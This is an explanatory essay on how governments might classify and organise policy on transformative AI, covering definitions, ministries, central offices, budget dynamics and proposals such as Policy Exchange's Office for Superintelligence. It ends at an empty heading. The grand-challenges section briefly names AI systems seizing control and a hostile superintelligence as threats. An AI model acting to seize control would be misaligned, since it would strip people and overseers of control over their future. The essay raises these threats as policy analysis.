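# Whether governments should treat transformative AI as a cross-cutting civilisational priority or as one policy sector among others

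## What it means to classify transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Governments that think it likely enough to plan for have to decide how to classify it. Some people want the head of government to take charge of it as a civilisational priority, meaning a matter that could alter humanity's long-term prospects and therefore ranks above ordinary policy goals. Others think governments can handle it much as they handle medicines or aviation, through a ministry with a budget and regulators who know the field.

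How a government classifies transformative AI affects which minister answers to parliament when an AI system does damage, and whether a hospital regulator writes its own rules on AI or waits for somebody else's. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review, argues that the terms and definitions people adopt for advanced AI can shape policy agendas and even how well laws can be enforced. People in this dispute often use the same word for different things, most of all "transformative".

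### Transformative AI, frontier AI and AI policy

The term comes from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gave the definition above, adding that the transition might be even larger than the two historical ones. Because this left a lot to judgement, Karnofsky also gave a longer version with three alternative tests. AI would count as transformative if it could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drove such a transition. It would also count if it could perform the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or behind more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of human labour. The third test covers AI technologies, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that themselves become the main driver of the transition.

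None of these tests requires a humanlike mind. The older term, artificial general intelligence, refers to a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. Karnofsky wanted a looser category because AI might transform society while outperforming people in only a few domains. Officials who watch only for humanlike AI could therefore miss an upheaval that starts in laboratory research or policing.

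Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complained that most people took the comparison with the industrial revolution as a reference to the "4th industrial revolution" of popular discussion, which usually means something much smaller. To show the scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than any around the Black Death or the two world wars.

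According to the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal have since defined transformative AI by its effect on total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Growth in that measure would have to rise at least three- to fivefold. Statisticians could check this more easily than Karnofsky's tests, but the definition would exclude a transformation that came through surveillance or weapons and hardly showed up in output.

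*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) found existing definitions ambiguous and proposed three levels of transformative AI. All three involve "practically irreversible" change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try.

- Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain for good, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
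- Transformative AI, in their usage, changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did.
- Radically transformative AI also shifts the basic measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

Only the highest level matches Karnofsky's meaning. The middle level describes what economists call a general-purpose technology, which is used across most of the economy and keeps improving for a long time. A minister who calls AI "transformative, like electricity" is making a large claim, but a much smaller one than Karnofsky's, and AI of that kind may require quite different institutions.

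Frontier AI, the other term that politicians favour, means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, defined it by comparison with the most advanced models of the day and explicitly excluded powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Transformative AI is a wider category in this respect, because a successor to AlphaFold that upended medicine and farming could meet Karnofsky's definition without being a frontier model. And not every frontier model transforms society, because some model is always the most capable of its time.

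Legislators who need a firm threshold have usually based it on computing power. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's law of September 2025 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Such thresholds go out of date quickly because developers keep finding algorithms that reach the same performance with less computation. The UK government paper cites research suggesting that these improvements roughly halved the computation required each year for language and vision models. A model could therefore be among the most advanced available without counting as a frontier model under Californian law. Other governments use different labels. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares the American "dual-use foundation models" with the European "general-purpose AI models with systemic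 risk" and warns that the terms are not synonyms.

AI policy is far wider than either category. It covers everything a government does about AI, including a grant to train nurses on transcription software. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) observes that for many governments the pressing part is access to computing power, skills, local-language systems and industrial strategy. A state can do much of this without holding any view on whether a second industrial revolution is coming.

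### How governments divide their work

A policy sector is a field of government work with its own ministry, budget, experts and interest groups, such as health or transport. A cross-cutting issue has causes or effects that fall within the remits of many ministries, so no ministry can achieve the intended result alone. Governments often deal with such an issue by naming a lead department, a ministry that is formally responsible for it. The division of responsibilities among ministries and central offices is called the machinery of government.

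The centre of government consists of the offices above the ministries that serve the head of government and the cabinet and can direct or coordinate the rest of government. Its membership varies, but the OECD's *Steering from the centre of government in times of complexity* lists the prime minister's or president's office, the finance ministry, planning ministries and civil service commissions as typical members.

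Outside the ministries, sector regulators supervise particular fields, including the AI that firms use there. A medicines regulator may have to approve software that reads scans, and a financial regulator may have to examine a bank's lending model. These regulators mostly apply sectoral law, which governs one field and may contain provisions on AI. A horizontal law governs AI itself, wherever people use it.

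### Importance, breadth and ownership

Arguments about classification tend to conflate three questions: how important transformative AI is, how many policy fields it affects, and who in government should be responsible for it. One common argument is that AI will change everything, so it concerns every ministry, and therefore the prime minister must run it. The opposing argument is that AI is a tool people use in ordinary sectors, so each sector can manage its own uses, and therefore no issues remain for anyone else to handle. Each step in both arguments needs its own justification.

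Public procurement is an example of an issue that affects every ministry without being urgent. All ministries buy things and are affected by the rules for doing so, but few cabinets would interrupt other business for a procurement question. Governments commonly leave the rules to a finance ministry or a central purchasing office.

Nuclear deterrence is the reverse case. A mistake could kill millions of people, so it ranks as high as any issue can, but responsibility for it lies with the head of government, the defence ministry and a small part of the armed forces. Education and transport officials have almost no part in it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone draw the same contrast between technologies by separating the breadth of a change from its extremity. Nuclear weapons had an extreme effect in a few domains, while electricity affected nearly all of life. Even so, states generally supervise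 the supply of electricity through an energy ministry and a utilities regulator, and leave its uses to whoever is responsible for factories, hospitals or homes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that breadth and extremity often increase together, which may be why people confuse them.

Pandemics are grave and affect many areas of policy, and governments still disagree about who should be responsible for them. Before Covid-19, the British health department led pandemic preparedness in England. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry judged this model unfit for emergencies that involve the whole of society. According to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service trusts, the inquiry reasoned that a single department has limited ability to coordinate and direct policy across government. It recommended that the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, take over the lead role and monitor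 other departments' preparations. Ministers said they broadly agreed with the inquiry's recommendations, but they rejected this one, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*.

Putting a senior minister in charge does not guarantee that the work gets done either. In its *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry considered that the First Minister's overall responsibility for emergencies in Wales gave the subject significant recognition, but it found "a very complicated array" of committees, teams and sub-groups below the First Minister. In Scotland the Deputy First Minister had this responsibility, yet the cabinet sub-committee for resilience last met in April 2010, a decade before the pandemic. A senior official told the inquiry that the full cabinet took decisions on resilience itself, but the Deputy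 First Minister of the time conceded that a forum to take stock regularly and keep a record might well be needed.

For transformative AI, the three questions are settled to very different degrees. By definition, such AI will matter enormously if it arrives. How likely it is to arrive is a separate judgement, and in 2016 Karnofsky put the chance within twenty years at no less than 10 per cent. Breadth is easier to establish, at least for the effects. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) names nine "Grand Challenges", including income distribution, geoeconomics, information flows and safety risks, and no existing ministry covers more than a few of them. The causes may be much narrower, since a handful of companies build the most capable models. A government could reasonably have one supervisor oversee those companies and divide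 responsibility for the effects among twenty ministries.

Classifying transformative AI as a cross-cutting priority or as one policy sector does not settle which part of government should own it. The OECD's *Steering government through complexity*, a study of how centres of government take on difficult issues, accepts political salience and cross-ministerial reach as valid reasons for the centre to get involved, but adds that they do not determine the form of the involvement or how long it should last. The centre might own the issue outright or only convene the ministries that do. Ireland chose to convene when it set up a child poverty office in the prime minister's department in 2023. The office brings departments together and presses the issue during the budget process, but it manages no budget or programmes of its own.

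### The institutional options

Six arrangements cover most of what governments have tried or proposed for AI. They run here from the least centralised to the most.

| Arrangement | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Existing regulators only | Use legal powers and field knowledge that are already in place | Deal with risks that fall between fields or arise before anyone has put a model to use |
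| Lead department | Give AI a budget, a staff and a minister who answers for it | Give orders to ministries of equal rank |
| Minister without a department | Argue for AI in cabinet and broker deals among colleagues | Draw on a ministry's own money and staff |
| Coordinating council | Get ministries to share plans and stop duplicating work | Force a reluctant member to act |
| Office beside the head of government | Borrow the leader's authority to settle disputes and set priorities | Run large programmes, or count on the next leader's interest |
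| Single regulator | Apply one standard everywhere and pool scarce technical staff | Direct ministers' policies, or know each field as well as its own regulator does |

The order is only approximate. A council under an energetic prime minister may achieve more than a neglected office close to the prime minister. The single regulator comes last because it takes enforcement powers from many other bodies, although it does not control a defence or education minister's spending. Governments also mix the types. Britain's AI minister in 2026, Kanishka Narayan, sits partly in the Cabinet Office, leads a prime ministerial taskforce and attends cabinet. As Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* points out, the post still lacks a secretary of state's departmental authority and spending control.

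Lead departments have a related weakness. According to the Institute for Government, a British think tank, the technology department that previously held the AI brief struggled at first to influence the rest of government. *Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021), an analysis of how to build institutions for AI governance, describes a coordinating body, such as a council, as a fairly neutral place where members can reach agreement and save each other work. But such a body can amplify only what its members already have in common, and it becomes less effective as its tasks multiply. Offices at the centre can also become overloaded. The Irish prime minister's department took on Brexit, Covid-19, housing, child poverty and support for Ukraine within about a decade, and the OECD now advises it to plan how it will hand such responsibilities back.

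The OECD recommends the lightest arrangement that would work, despite a general tendency to move issues to the top of government. Its scale runs from co-operation through co-ordination and collaboration to full integration, with cost and disruption rising at every step. Estonia's experience illustrates the disruption. In 2023 its government created a climate ministry and redrew other portfolios. The changes affected around 700 of some 2,500 civil servants, whose ministries ran separate personnel, finance and document systems. A year later, another reshuffle moved the digital policy department from the economy ministry to the justice ministry, and some small units moved for the second time in two years.

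Stix argues for care from the start because institutions are hard to change once they exist and will constrain later policy. This is a reason not to build a grand AI authority around today's models, and equally a reason not to assume that a government can easily add one when it turns out to need it.

### The form of the law and the place of the ministry

A state can adopt a horizontal AI law without creating a single AI ministry or regulator. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for a horizontal AI Act did not provide for a single supervisory agency, as Stix noted, although the European Parliament had twice called for one. A state can also create a powerful central office without a horizontal law, for example by gathering its AI officials in the prime minister's office while leaving the binding rules on medical software in medical device law and those on lending models in banking law.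 Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI had mandates that predated the technology.

Different people usually make the two decisions, and at different speeds. In Britain, a prime minister can move a portfolio in a reshuffle, while a new statute must be drafted and passed by Parliament, and it often takes years before firms must comply. A reshuffle gives regulators no new powers, so if the medicines regulator cannot legally demand a developer's test results, bringing the AI minister into the cabinet will not change that. A statute that creates such a power still leaves open which official will use it and whether that official has the staff to read the results.

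## How a classification steers attention, money and authority

Calling transformative AI a national priority first changes how ministers and senior officials spend their time, but it creates no legal power and moves no money. Political scientists have studied how attention turns into budgets and authority, mostly in the United States, starting from the scarcity of government attention.

### Why leaders take up a few issues at a time

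Herbert Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" in a 1971 essay quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload* (2015). Information uses up the attention of whoever receives it. According to Hapgood's *Designing organizations for an information rich world* (2018), Simon's main contribution was to shift the discussion from the supply of information to the shortage of attention. A government that feels badly informed about AI may therefore gain little from commissioning more reports, because someone still has to read them and decide that they matter more than reports on other policy areas, such as prisons.

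Simon also distinguished serial from parallel processing. A person consciously attends to one thing at a time, while an organisation can give different issues to different units and work on them all at once. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) apply the distinction to governments in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*. Communities of specialists, called policy subsystems, work on thousands of issues in parallel, mostly out of public view, while the American president and Congress handle the most prominent issues one or a few at a time. Specialised ministries let a government handle far more issues than its leaders could follow.

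Leaders have to narrow their focus to one issue before they can decide anything. Lewallen (2024) calls this step the "serial shift" in *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, and adds that whoever prioritises an issue also prioritises the advocates and conflicts that come with it. A cabinet that takes up AI will hear from the developers, the unions and the security services, and will have to settle disputes that had so far stayed within a technology ministry.

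While policymakers concentrate on one problem, others go unwatched. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) gives the example of policymakers who focus on the fairness of the tax system while public health services deteriorate, and who face a large repair by the time they notice. The book also doubts that leaders compare problems well. More Americans died on the roads in the month after 11 September 2001 than in the attacks themselves, yet most people would recoil from moving money out of homeland security into road safety. They may have good reasons, since a terrorist attack harms a country in other ways besides the deaths it causes. But ministers seldom make such comparisons openly, and a cabinet that has to rank AI against pandemics has even less evidence to work with.

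### How attention turns into money

Specialists who run a field undisturbed tend to change it slowly. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues call a subsystem dominated by a single interest a policy monopoly, and they argue that such a monopoly depends on outsiders accepting a particular image of the field. People associated American civilian nuclear power with economic progress and technical expertise. When opponents got them to associate it with danger and environmental damage, the monopoly began to collapse.

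Arguments over how to classify AI are partly about how people see it. If they see it as an industrial technology, the economics ministry seems the natural choice to oversee it. If they see it as a threat to national survival, the security services and the head of government have a claim to authority over it, and officials who previously had no say in the matter gain one.

American crime policy shows how quickly government spending can follow attention. The federal government played a modest part in crime policy until the late 1960s. Then press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it all rose together, while riots broke out in many cities. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and Baumgartner and colleagues report that federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between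 1969 and 1972. They cannot say which of the three trends was the main cause, because each reinforced the others. The trends later diverged, and crime policy returned to the specialists.

Is this typical? Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, tested it against the older theory of incrementalism, which holds that governments make small adjustments to what they did last year. In symbols,

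P_t = P_(t−1) + e_t

where P_t is this year's policy, P_(t−1) is last year's, and e_t is a random adjustment. If budgets behave like this, a chart of many yearly changes will form a bell curve. Steady growth moves the middle of the curve but leaves its shape alone.

Jones and Baumgartner plotted the yearly percentage changes in American federal budget categories from 1947 to 2003, adjusted for inflation. Most budgets barely changed in most years and a few changed enormously, which gave the chart a much taller peak and much fatter tails than a bell curve. Other researchers found the same pattern in British and German national budgets. Jones and Baumgartner argue that policymakers overlook most warning signs until one becomes impossible to ignore, and then overreact. The pattern alone doesn't prove this, since one large purchase can double a small programme's budget. But it does suggest that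 a government which waits for public alarm before funding work on AI will provide the money in a sudden burst, possibly faster than it can hire people to spend it.

Declaring AI a priority may also bring no money. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) compared several decades of government activity in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. In all three countries, they found more institutional friction (resistance from rules and procedures) at the later stages of policymaking, so a hearing is easier to get than a statute or a budget. A prime minister can declare AI a priority in an afternoon and still have secured no money for it by the end of the financial year.

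### What outlasts public interest

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes how public interest in an issue rises and falls. At first only experts and a few interest groups worry about the problem. A dramatic event then alarms the public, which is confident that somebody can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage people realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. They then lose interest because they feel discouraged, threatened or bored, often just as another issue is arriving. In the final stage the issue lingers, and interest occasionally revives.

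Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if only a minority suffers badly from it, its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it does not stay exciting. Transformative AI fits this description only partly. Before it arrives, few people are suffering from it and many use the products of the companies that might build it, but the subject is not dull. Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reprints much of Downs's article, notes that only economic conditions stay near the top of Gallup's polls on the most important problem year after year. AI might therefore hold the public's attention if it began to depress wages across the economy.

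New institutions usually survive a loss of public interest. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the American government set up for its "War on Poverty" and kept after poverty had faded as a central public issue. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) checked the idea against 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade. In areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. The figure is rough, because the article counts education among these areas although its own table puts education's peak in the 1970s.

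Peters and Hogwood also compared the peaks in reorganisation with opinion polls. In seven of the twelve areas with polling data, reorganisation peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked in the following decade. Governments evidently reorganise most while people are worried or soon afterwards. Many later changes then replace existing bodies. The federal government created a wave of commerce and labour bodies in the 1930s, and 76 per cent of the changes in that area during the 1940s were replacements. Peters and Hogwood attribute this partly to the mistakes governments make when they do a great deal in a short time.

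A government that wants lasting results from a period of high interest in AI has to turn some of that interest into staff, statutes and budgets. An AI unit that relies only on the prime minister's curiosity is vulnerable as soon as the next crisis begins. But if officials set up these arrangements in a hurry, their successors may spend years correcting them.

### Whether integrated policies change what ministries do

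Policy integration means building concern about a cross-cutting problem into the policies of fields that do not own it. Mainstreaming is one way to do this, and governments have tried it on a large scale with climate change. Researchers break integration down into four dimensions, which for AI might look like this:

- **Frame:** whether the country's leaders see AI as a problem that crosses fields and needs a joint approach.
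- **Involvement:** which ministries and their surrounding specialists work on it, and how often they deal with one another.
- **Goals:** whether the transport plan or the schools strategy contains an aim concerning AI, and whether these aims conflict.
- **Instruments:** the money, legal duties, impact assessments and joint bodies that back the goals.

A policy's frame, goals, instruments and range of participants can change at different speeds or in opposite directions. A prime minister may change the frame in one speech while no ministry changes its instruments. South Africa's Integrated Food Security Strategy had a broad goal, but agricultural officials dominated the work, and health, nutrition and inequality received little attention. Integration can also reverse when other problems take priority or a new government prefers a different approach.

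Jochim and May (2010), in *Beyond Subsystems*, argue that theories built around single subsystems have trouble with problems that span several. They propose the concept of a boundary-spanning policy regime, roughly the shared ideas, institutions and supporters that keep several fields working on one problem. In the 1960s and 1970s the American government had something like this for poor city districts, with inter-agency review teams coordinating work on housing, jobs, education, welfare and transport, but the arrangement later weakened. A related paper, *Policy Regime Perspectives*, examines whether such regimes make policies more legitimate, coherent and durable. Durability looks like the hard part for AI because a coordinating office, unlike a farm ministry with its farmers, has few natural supporters outside government.

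Trein and Maggetti compare countries in *Patterns of Policy Integration and Administrative Coordination Reforms*, separating reforms that join up policies from reforms that change how public bodies work together. Their results suggest that policy instruments which cut across sectors create momentum for administrative coordination. If that holds for AI, a government might do better to agree on a shared policy first and then set up whatever coordinating machinery the policy turns out to need. *Necessary conditions for policy integration and administrative coordination reforms* (2021) examines what has to be in place before governments adopt either kind of reform. Both works explain why governments reform, but not whether hospitals or schools then behave differently.

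The evidence on results is thinner and fairly discouraging. European Union treaty law has required the Union to build environmental protection into its other policies since 1997, as *Policy integration* recounts. The chapter's meta-analysis of empirical research on environmental policy integration found a gap between the objectives and commitments governments adopted and the concrete measures that followed. It doesn't give a reliable percentage for how often an integrated strategy changed budgets or what officials did, and a count of the strategies would show only how often governments made commitments.

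Reorganising government has a poor record too. *Organizing Political Life* reviewed twelve attempts at comprehensive administrative reorganisation in the twentieth-century United States and found no apparent major effect on administrative costs, efficiency or control. Most of the change happens inside individual agencies. May, Workman and Jones (2008), in *Organizing attention*, theorise that an agency's response to policymakers' demands depends on how it organises its own attention. An order to take AI seriously may achieve little in a hospital inspectorate where nobody is responsible for following AI.

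### Ten ministries and one shared loss

A central office could act on a problem that is too small for any one ministry to take up but large for the government as a whole. Suppose ten ministries each expect to lose 0.4 billion a year from a flaw in an AI model that they all use. Each sensibly takes up a problem only when the expected loss exceeds 1 billion, because its senior staff have worse things to deal with. None of them acts, although together they expect to lose 4 billion a year.

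Suppose also that the government could remove the flaw by having experts test and repair the model, at a cost of 1.5 billion a year. A single ministry would lose money by paying 1.5 billion to save 0.4 billion, but the government as a whole would come out 2.5 billion ahead. In general, if n ministries each lose L and one remedy costing C would fix the problem for all of them, the remedy is worth buying when C is less than nL, but a ministry acting alone will buy it only when C is less than L. In this example, no ministry acting alone will buy a remedy that costs between 0.4 and 4 billion, even though the government as a whole would gain from it.

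The ten ministries could split the bill, each paying 0.15 billion and still gaining 0.25 billion. But each would gain more if the other nine paid and it used the repaired model for free, so they may never agree. Somebody needs the power to make them contribute, but that could be the finance ministry, so it does not follow that the prime minister has to run AI policy.

If the ten losses have unrelated causes, the total is still 4 billion and looks just as alarming in a briefing, but each ministry needs its own remedy. That remedy is worth buying only if it costs less than 0.4 billion, and the ministry is probably the best judge of that. If a ministry ignores cheap remedies because its threshold is 1 billion, the centre can tell it to lower the threshold and then leave it alone.

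A shared cause also changes when the losses arrive. Suppose each of ten ministries has a one-in-ten chance every year of losing 4 billion, which again averages 0.4 billion. If the causes are independent, about one ministry is hit in a typical year, and the chance that all ten are hit together is one in ten billion. If there is a single cause, the government on average loses nothing in nine years out of ten and 40 billion in the other. Ten separate risk registers would look identical in both cases, so only someone who asked whether the entries had the same cause would see the difference.

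### What the centre gives up

The example has so far left out the issue that AI would displace from the cabinet's attention. If a cabinet can deal properly with twenty issues and already has twenty, it must drop one to take on AI. If it drops flood defence, where ministers' attention would have saved 3 billion a year, the 2.5 billion gained on AI leaves the country 0.5 billion worse off. If the dropped issue was worth only 0.5 billion, the country gains 2 billion. A case for adding AI to the cabinet's list is therefore incomplete without a proposal for which issue to remove.

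The dropped issue goes back to its ministry, where specialists continue to work on it, but it loses the cabinet's help in settling disputes and finding money. The cabinet may also drop the wrong issue. Jones and Baumgartner argue that policymakers often use emotion as a shortcut to decide what comes first, usually when voters or organised groups are angry, and an issue whose victims are quiet could lose its place to one of less value.

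If each of ten ministries has to coordinate directly with every other, they need 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 links. If they all report to one central coordinator instead, they need ten. An eleventh ministry adds ten links to the first arrangement and one to the second, so a central coordinator saves more links as the number of ministries grows.

These sums overstate the benefit of a coordinator, because they assume that every pair of ministries needs to discuss AI. The culture and transport ministries, for example, may have no reason to. If only eight of the 45 pairs need to talk, direct contact takes eight links, while a coordinator takes ten. The coordinator is also a bottleneck. If each ministry raises three questions a week, the coordinator receives thirty, and when that office is busy or badly led, all ten ministries wait. If it simply forwards the questions to the cabinet, it doesn't save the cabinet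 any attention.

Centralisation may also weaken the ministries. Officials who care about their field often do more than their job requires. If the centre keeps making the interesting decisions, some of them will stop trying to improve policy or will leave, and the government will lose knowledge that the coordinator cannot replace.

### The shared-cause test

These examples indicate that central ownership best justifies its drawbacks when harms in many fields share a cause or a remedy. It helps least when the harms are independent and dealing with them depends on local knowledge.

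The two conditions for central ownership often occur together, but one can hold without the other. A heatwave buckles railway tracks, fills hospital wards and ruins crops. Railway engineers, doctors and farmers each need a different response to this shared cause, and a central office can do little beyond warning them all and checking that they have plans. Conversely, a medicines regulator and a financial regulator may have unrelated problems with AI but both need people who can examine a model, and such people are scarce. A shared pool of them could serve both regulators without taking any decisions away from either.

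How well a central remedy works in each field depends on local knowledge. In the ten-ministry example, the 1.5 billion remedy was assumed to remove the whole 4 billion loss, but it would be worth its cost if it removed more than 37.5 per cent. Testing a model for a defect that appears wherever people use it could well achieve that. A central rule on how nurses should check an AI system's notes probably would not if it were applied unchanged to tax inspectors and air traffic controllers.

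To apply the test to AI, governments need facts they can collect, such as how many ministries depend on the same few models and whether a failure in one service would probably appear in others. They also need to divide AI policy into parts. For example, a hospital might suffer both from a flaw in a model that half the government uses and from a scanner that its own staff set up badly, but a central office would have much to do only about the flaw in the model.

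## The case for treating it as a civilisational priority

People who want the head of government to take charge of transformative AI usually argue from the size and speed of the change. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make that argument at length in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI does much of the research, including research on AI, and quickly surpasses human abilities. They argue that the world should prepare, but not that any particular part of government should be in charge. The full argument for putting the head of government in charge has six premises, and they supply the first four.

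1. AI will probably match the combined research ability of humans within two decades, and perhaps much sooner.
2. Research would then speed up so much that a century of technological progress could fit into a decade.
3. That decade would bring many momentous decisions in quick succession, and people would not get much faster at making them.
4. Some preparation has to happen before AI is good enough to help with it.
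5. Ministries working separately would leave part of this preparation undone.
6. An office at the centre of government would do that part better than a lead department, a regulator or a council, even after counting what the centre would have to neglect.

### A century of progress in ten years

The second premise starts from two growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year. Each year, developers were putting roughly 4.5 times as much computing power into their largest training runs, and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Together these made training more than ten times as effective each year. The computing power available for running finished models grew 2.5-fold a year. If all the gains went into running more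 copies of equally capable AI, the number of copies would grow 10 × 2.5 = 25 times a year. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI can do only a small part of a researcher's job, but once AI can do nearly all of it, total effort starts to grow at the AI rate instead of the human one.

More effort does not bring proportionately more technology, because researchers duplicate one another's work and make the easy discoveries first. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects with an equation from growth economics:

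g = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here g is the yearly growth of technology, A is its current level, S is total research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ (0.75) reduces the return on adding researchers all at once, and β (2.4) makes each advance harder than the last. If effort grows 4 per cent a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year. For technology to grow ten times faster than this for a decade, research effort would have to jump about 21.5-fold at the start and then grow 40 per cent a year, ending at roughly 620 times its original level.

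Their conservative scenario easily exceeds that threshold. It assumes that developers can no longer enlarge their training runs and that AI never sets off a loop of self-improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade.

Physical experiments are the obvious obstacle, because more thinking can't speed up a patient's response to a drug. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. They add that progress could still average a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics made none, because mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation would advance much faster. But a decade of major advances in mathematics would probably give ministers fewer emergencies than one that also produced new weapons and factories, so this defence of the second premise somewhat weakens the third.

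### Grand challenges, and why some cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a grand challenge if decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. Few of their examples would fall within a technology ministry's remit. The examples include AI systems seizing control, small groups using AI to take over a state, engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones, and persuasion strong enough to damage public reasoning. Others are the legal status of AI that might be conscious, claims to resources in space, and opportunities such as sharing enormous new wealth.

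"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" imagines the last century happening ten times as fast to show how rapid AI-driven change would affect decisions. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

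Governments need to make some preparations before superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives. One objection is that only preventing a hostile superintelligence matters, because a hostile one would make other preparations useless and a helpful one could solve the remaining problems itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree, and see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, for instance. But a group could use moderately capable AI to seize a government, and any later superintelligence would then work for that group. Treaties also take years to negotiate, and politicians hold office for years at a time. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win the AI race. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's power to a one-in-five chance of all of it, but once the race is over, the winner has no reason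 to share.

### Losses spread across economy, culture and state

None of this shows that ministries would fail to prepare on their own, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think they might, even without an intelligence explosion. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and pay for labour takes about 60 per cent. A state that needs its citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers has reasons to educate them and listen to them. If AI does the work instead, those reasons weaken, even without a coup or a change to the constitution.

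When people lose influence in one area, that speeds up its loss in another. Firms that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing regulation and public opinion, which helps them replace more workers. Meanwhile, GDP may grow fast and people may become richer in absolute terms while their say over what the economy produces shrinks.

If each ministry deals with AI only within its own remit, they may all do their jobs properly while none is responsible for asking whether the state still depends on its citizens. For example, the finance ministry might record rising revenue from AI firms while the culture ministry counts more films and songs than ever and the labour ministry asks for money to retrain the unemployed.

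Kulveit and colleagues argue from history and incentives rather than measured losses of influence, so their case for the fifth premise is plausible but far from proved. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If strikes, laws or technical limits interrupted it, societies would have more time to notice and adjust. Kulveit and colleagues also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, so a central office could combine the ministries' observations but would have no known remedy to fund on their behalf.

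### Policy Exchange's design

In June 2025 the British think tank Policy Exchange published a blueprint for reorganising the state around such risks and opportunities. *Government in the Age of Superintelligence* (de Minckwitz, 2025), by a former Downing Street adviser, argues that existing political, bureaucratic and regulatory structures do not fit the speed and scope of technological change. According to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department* (2025), it proposes:

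- an Office for Superintelligence, which would give public bodies expert guidance and audit how well prepared the government is;
- an AI minister of state in every department;
- a superintelligence council made up of these ministers, which would write rolling five- and ten-year strategies;
- mandatory AI training for senior officials.

William Hague, a former Conservative leader, wrote the foreword. The endorsements came from both main parties and included one from Kanishka Narayan, then a Labour MP and later Britain's AI minister.

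The proposed Office for Superintelligence would copy the Office for Budget Responsibility, the fiscal watchdog, which publishes independent forecasts and judges whether the government is on course to meet its own budget targets. The chancellor still sets taxes and spending, and the new office could likewise embarrass ministers but not overrule them. Its job would be harder, because the fiscal watchdog has numerical targets to audit against and its forecasts can be checked against each year's accounts. For the new office, somebody would first have to decide what counts as being prepared for superintelligence, perhaps by setting how many officials must be able to test a model, or how quickly a hospital must be able to work without one.

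British ministers of state rank below the secretaries of state who run their departments, so the new ministers could press the case for AI from inside but could not overrule their superiors. Their council might notice when several departments had the same problem. Every department would get such a minister, however little of its work involves AI. As City AM describes it, the plan combines mainstreaming with a coordinating council and an auditor, which is much less than putting the prime minister in charge of AI.

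The Tony Blair Institute, another think tank, had earlier proposed an AI taskforce that would report directly to the prime minister. It compared AI with the internal combustion engine, electricity and the internet, whereas Hague, in his foreword, expects the "most transformative period in human history". The Institute therefore made the smaller claim about AI's importance but proposed the more direct reporting line to the head of government.

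### How fast AI is moving

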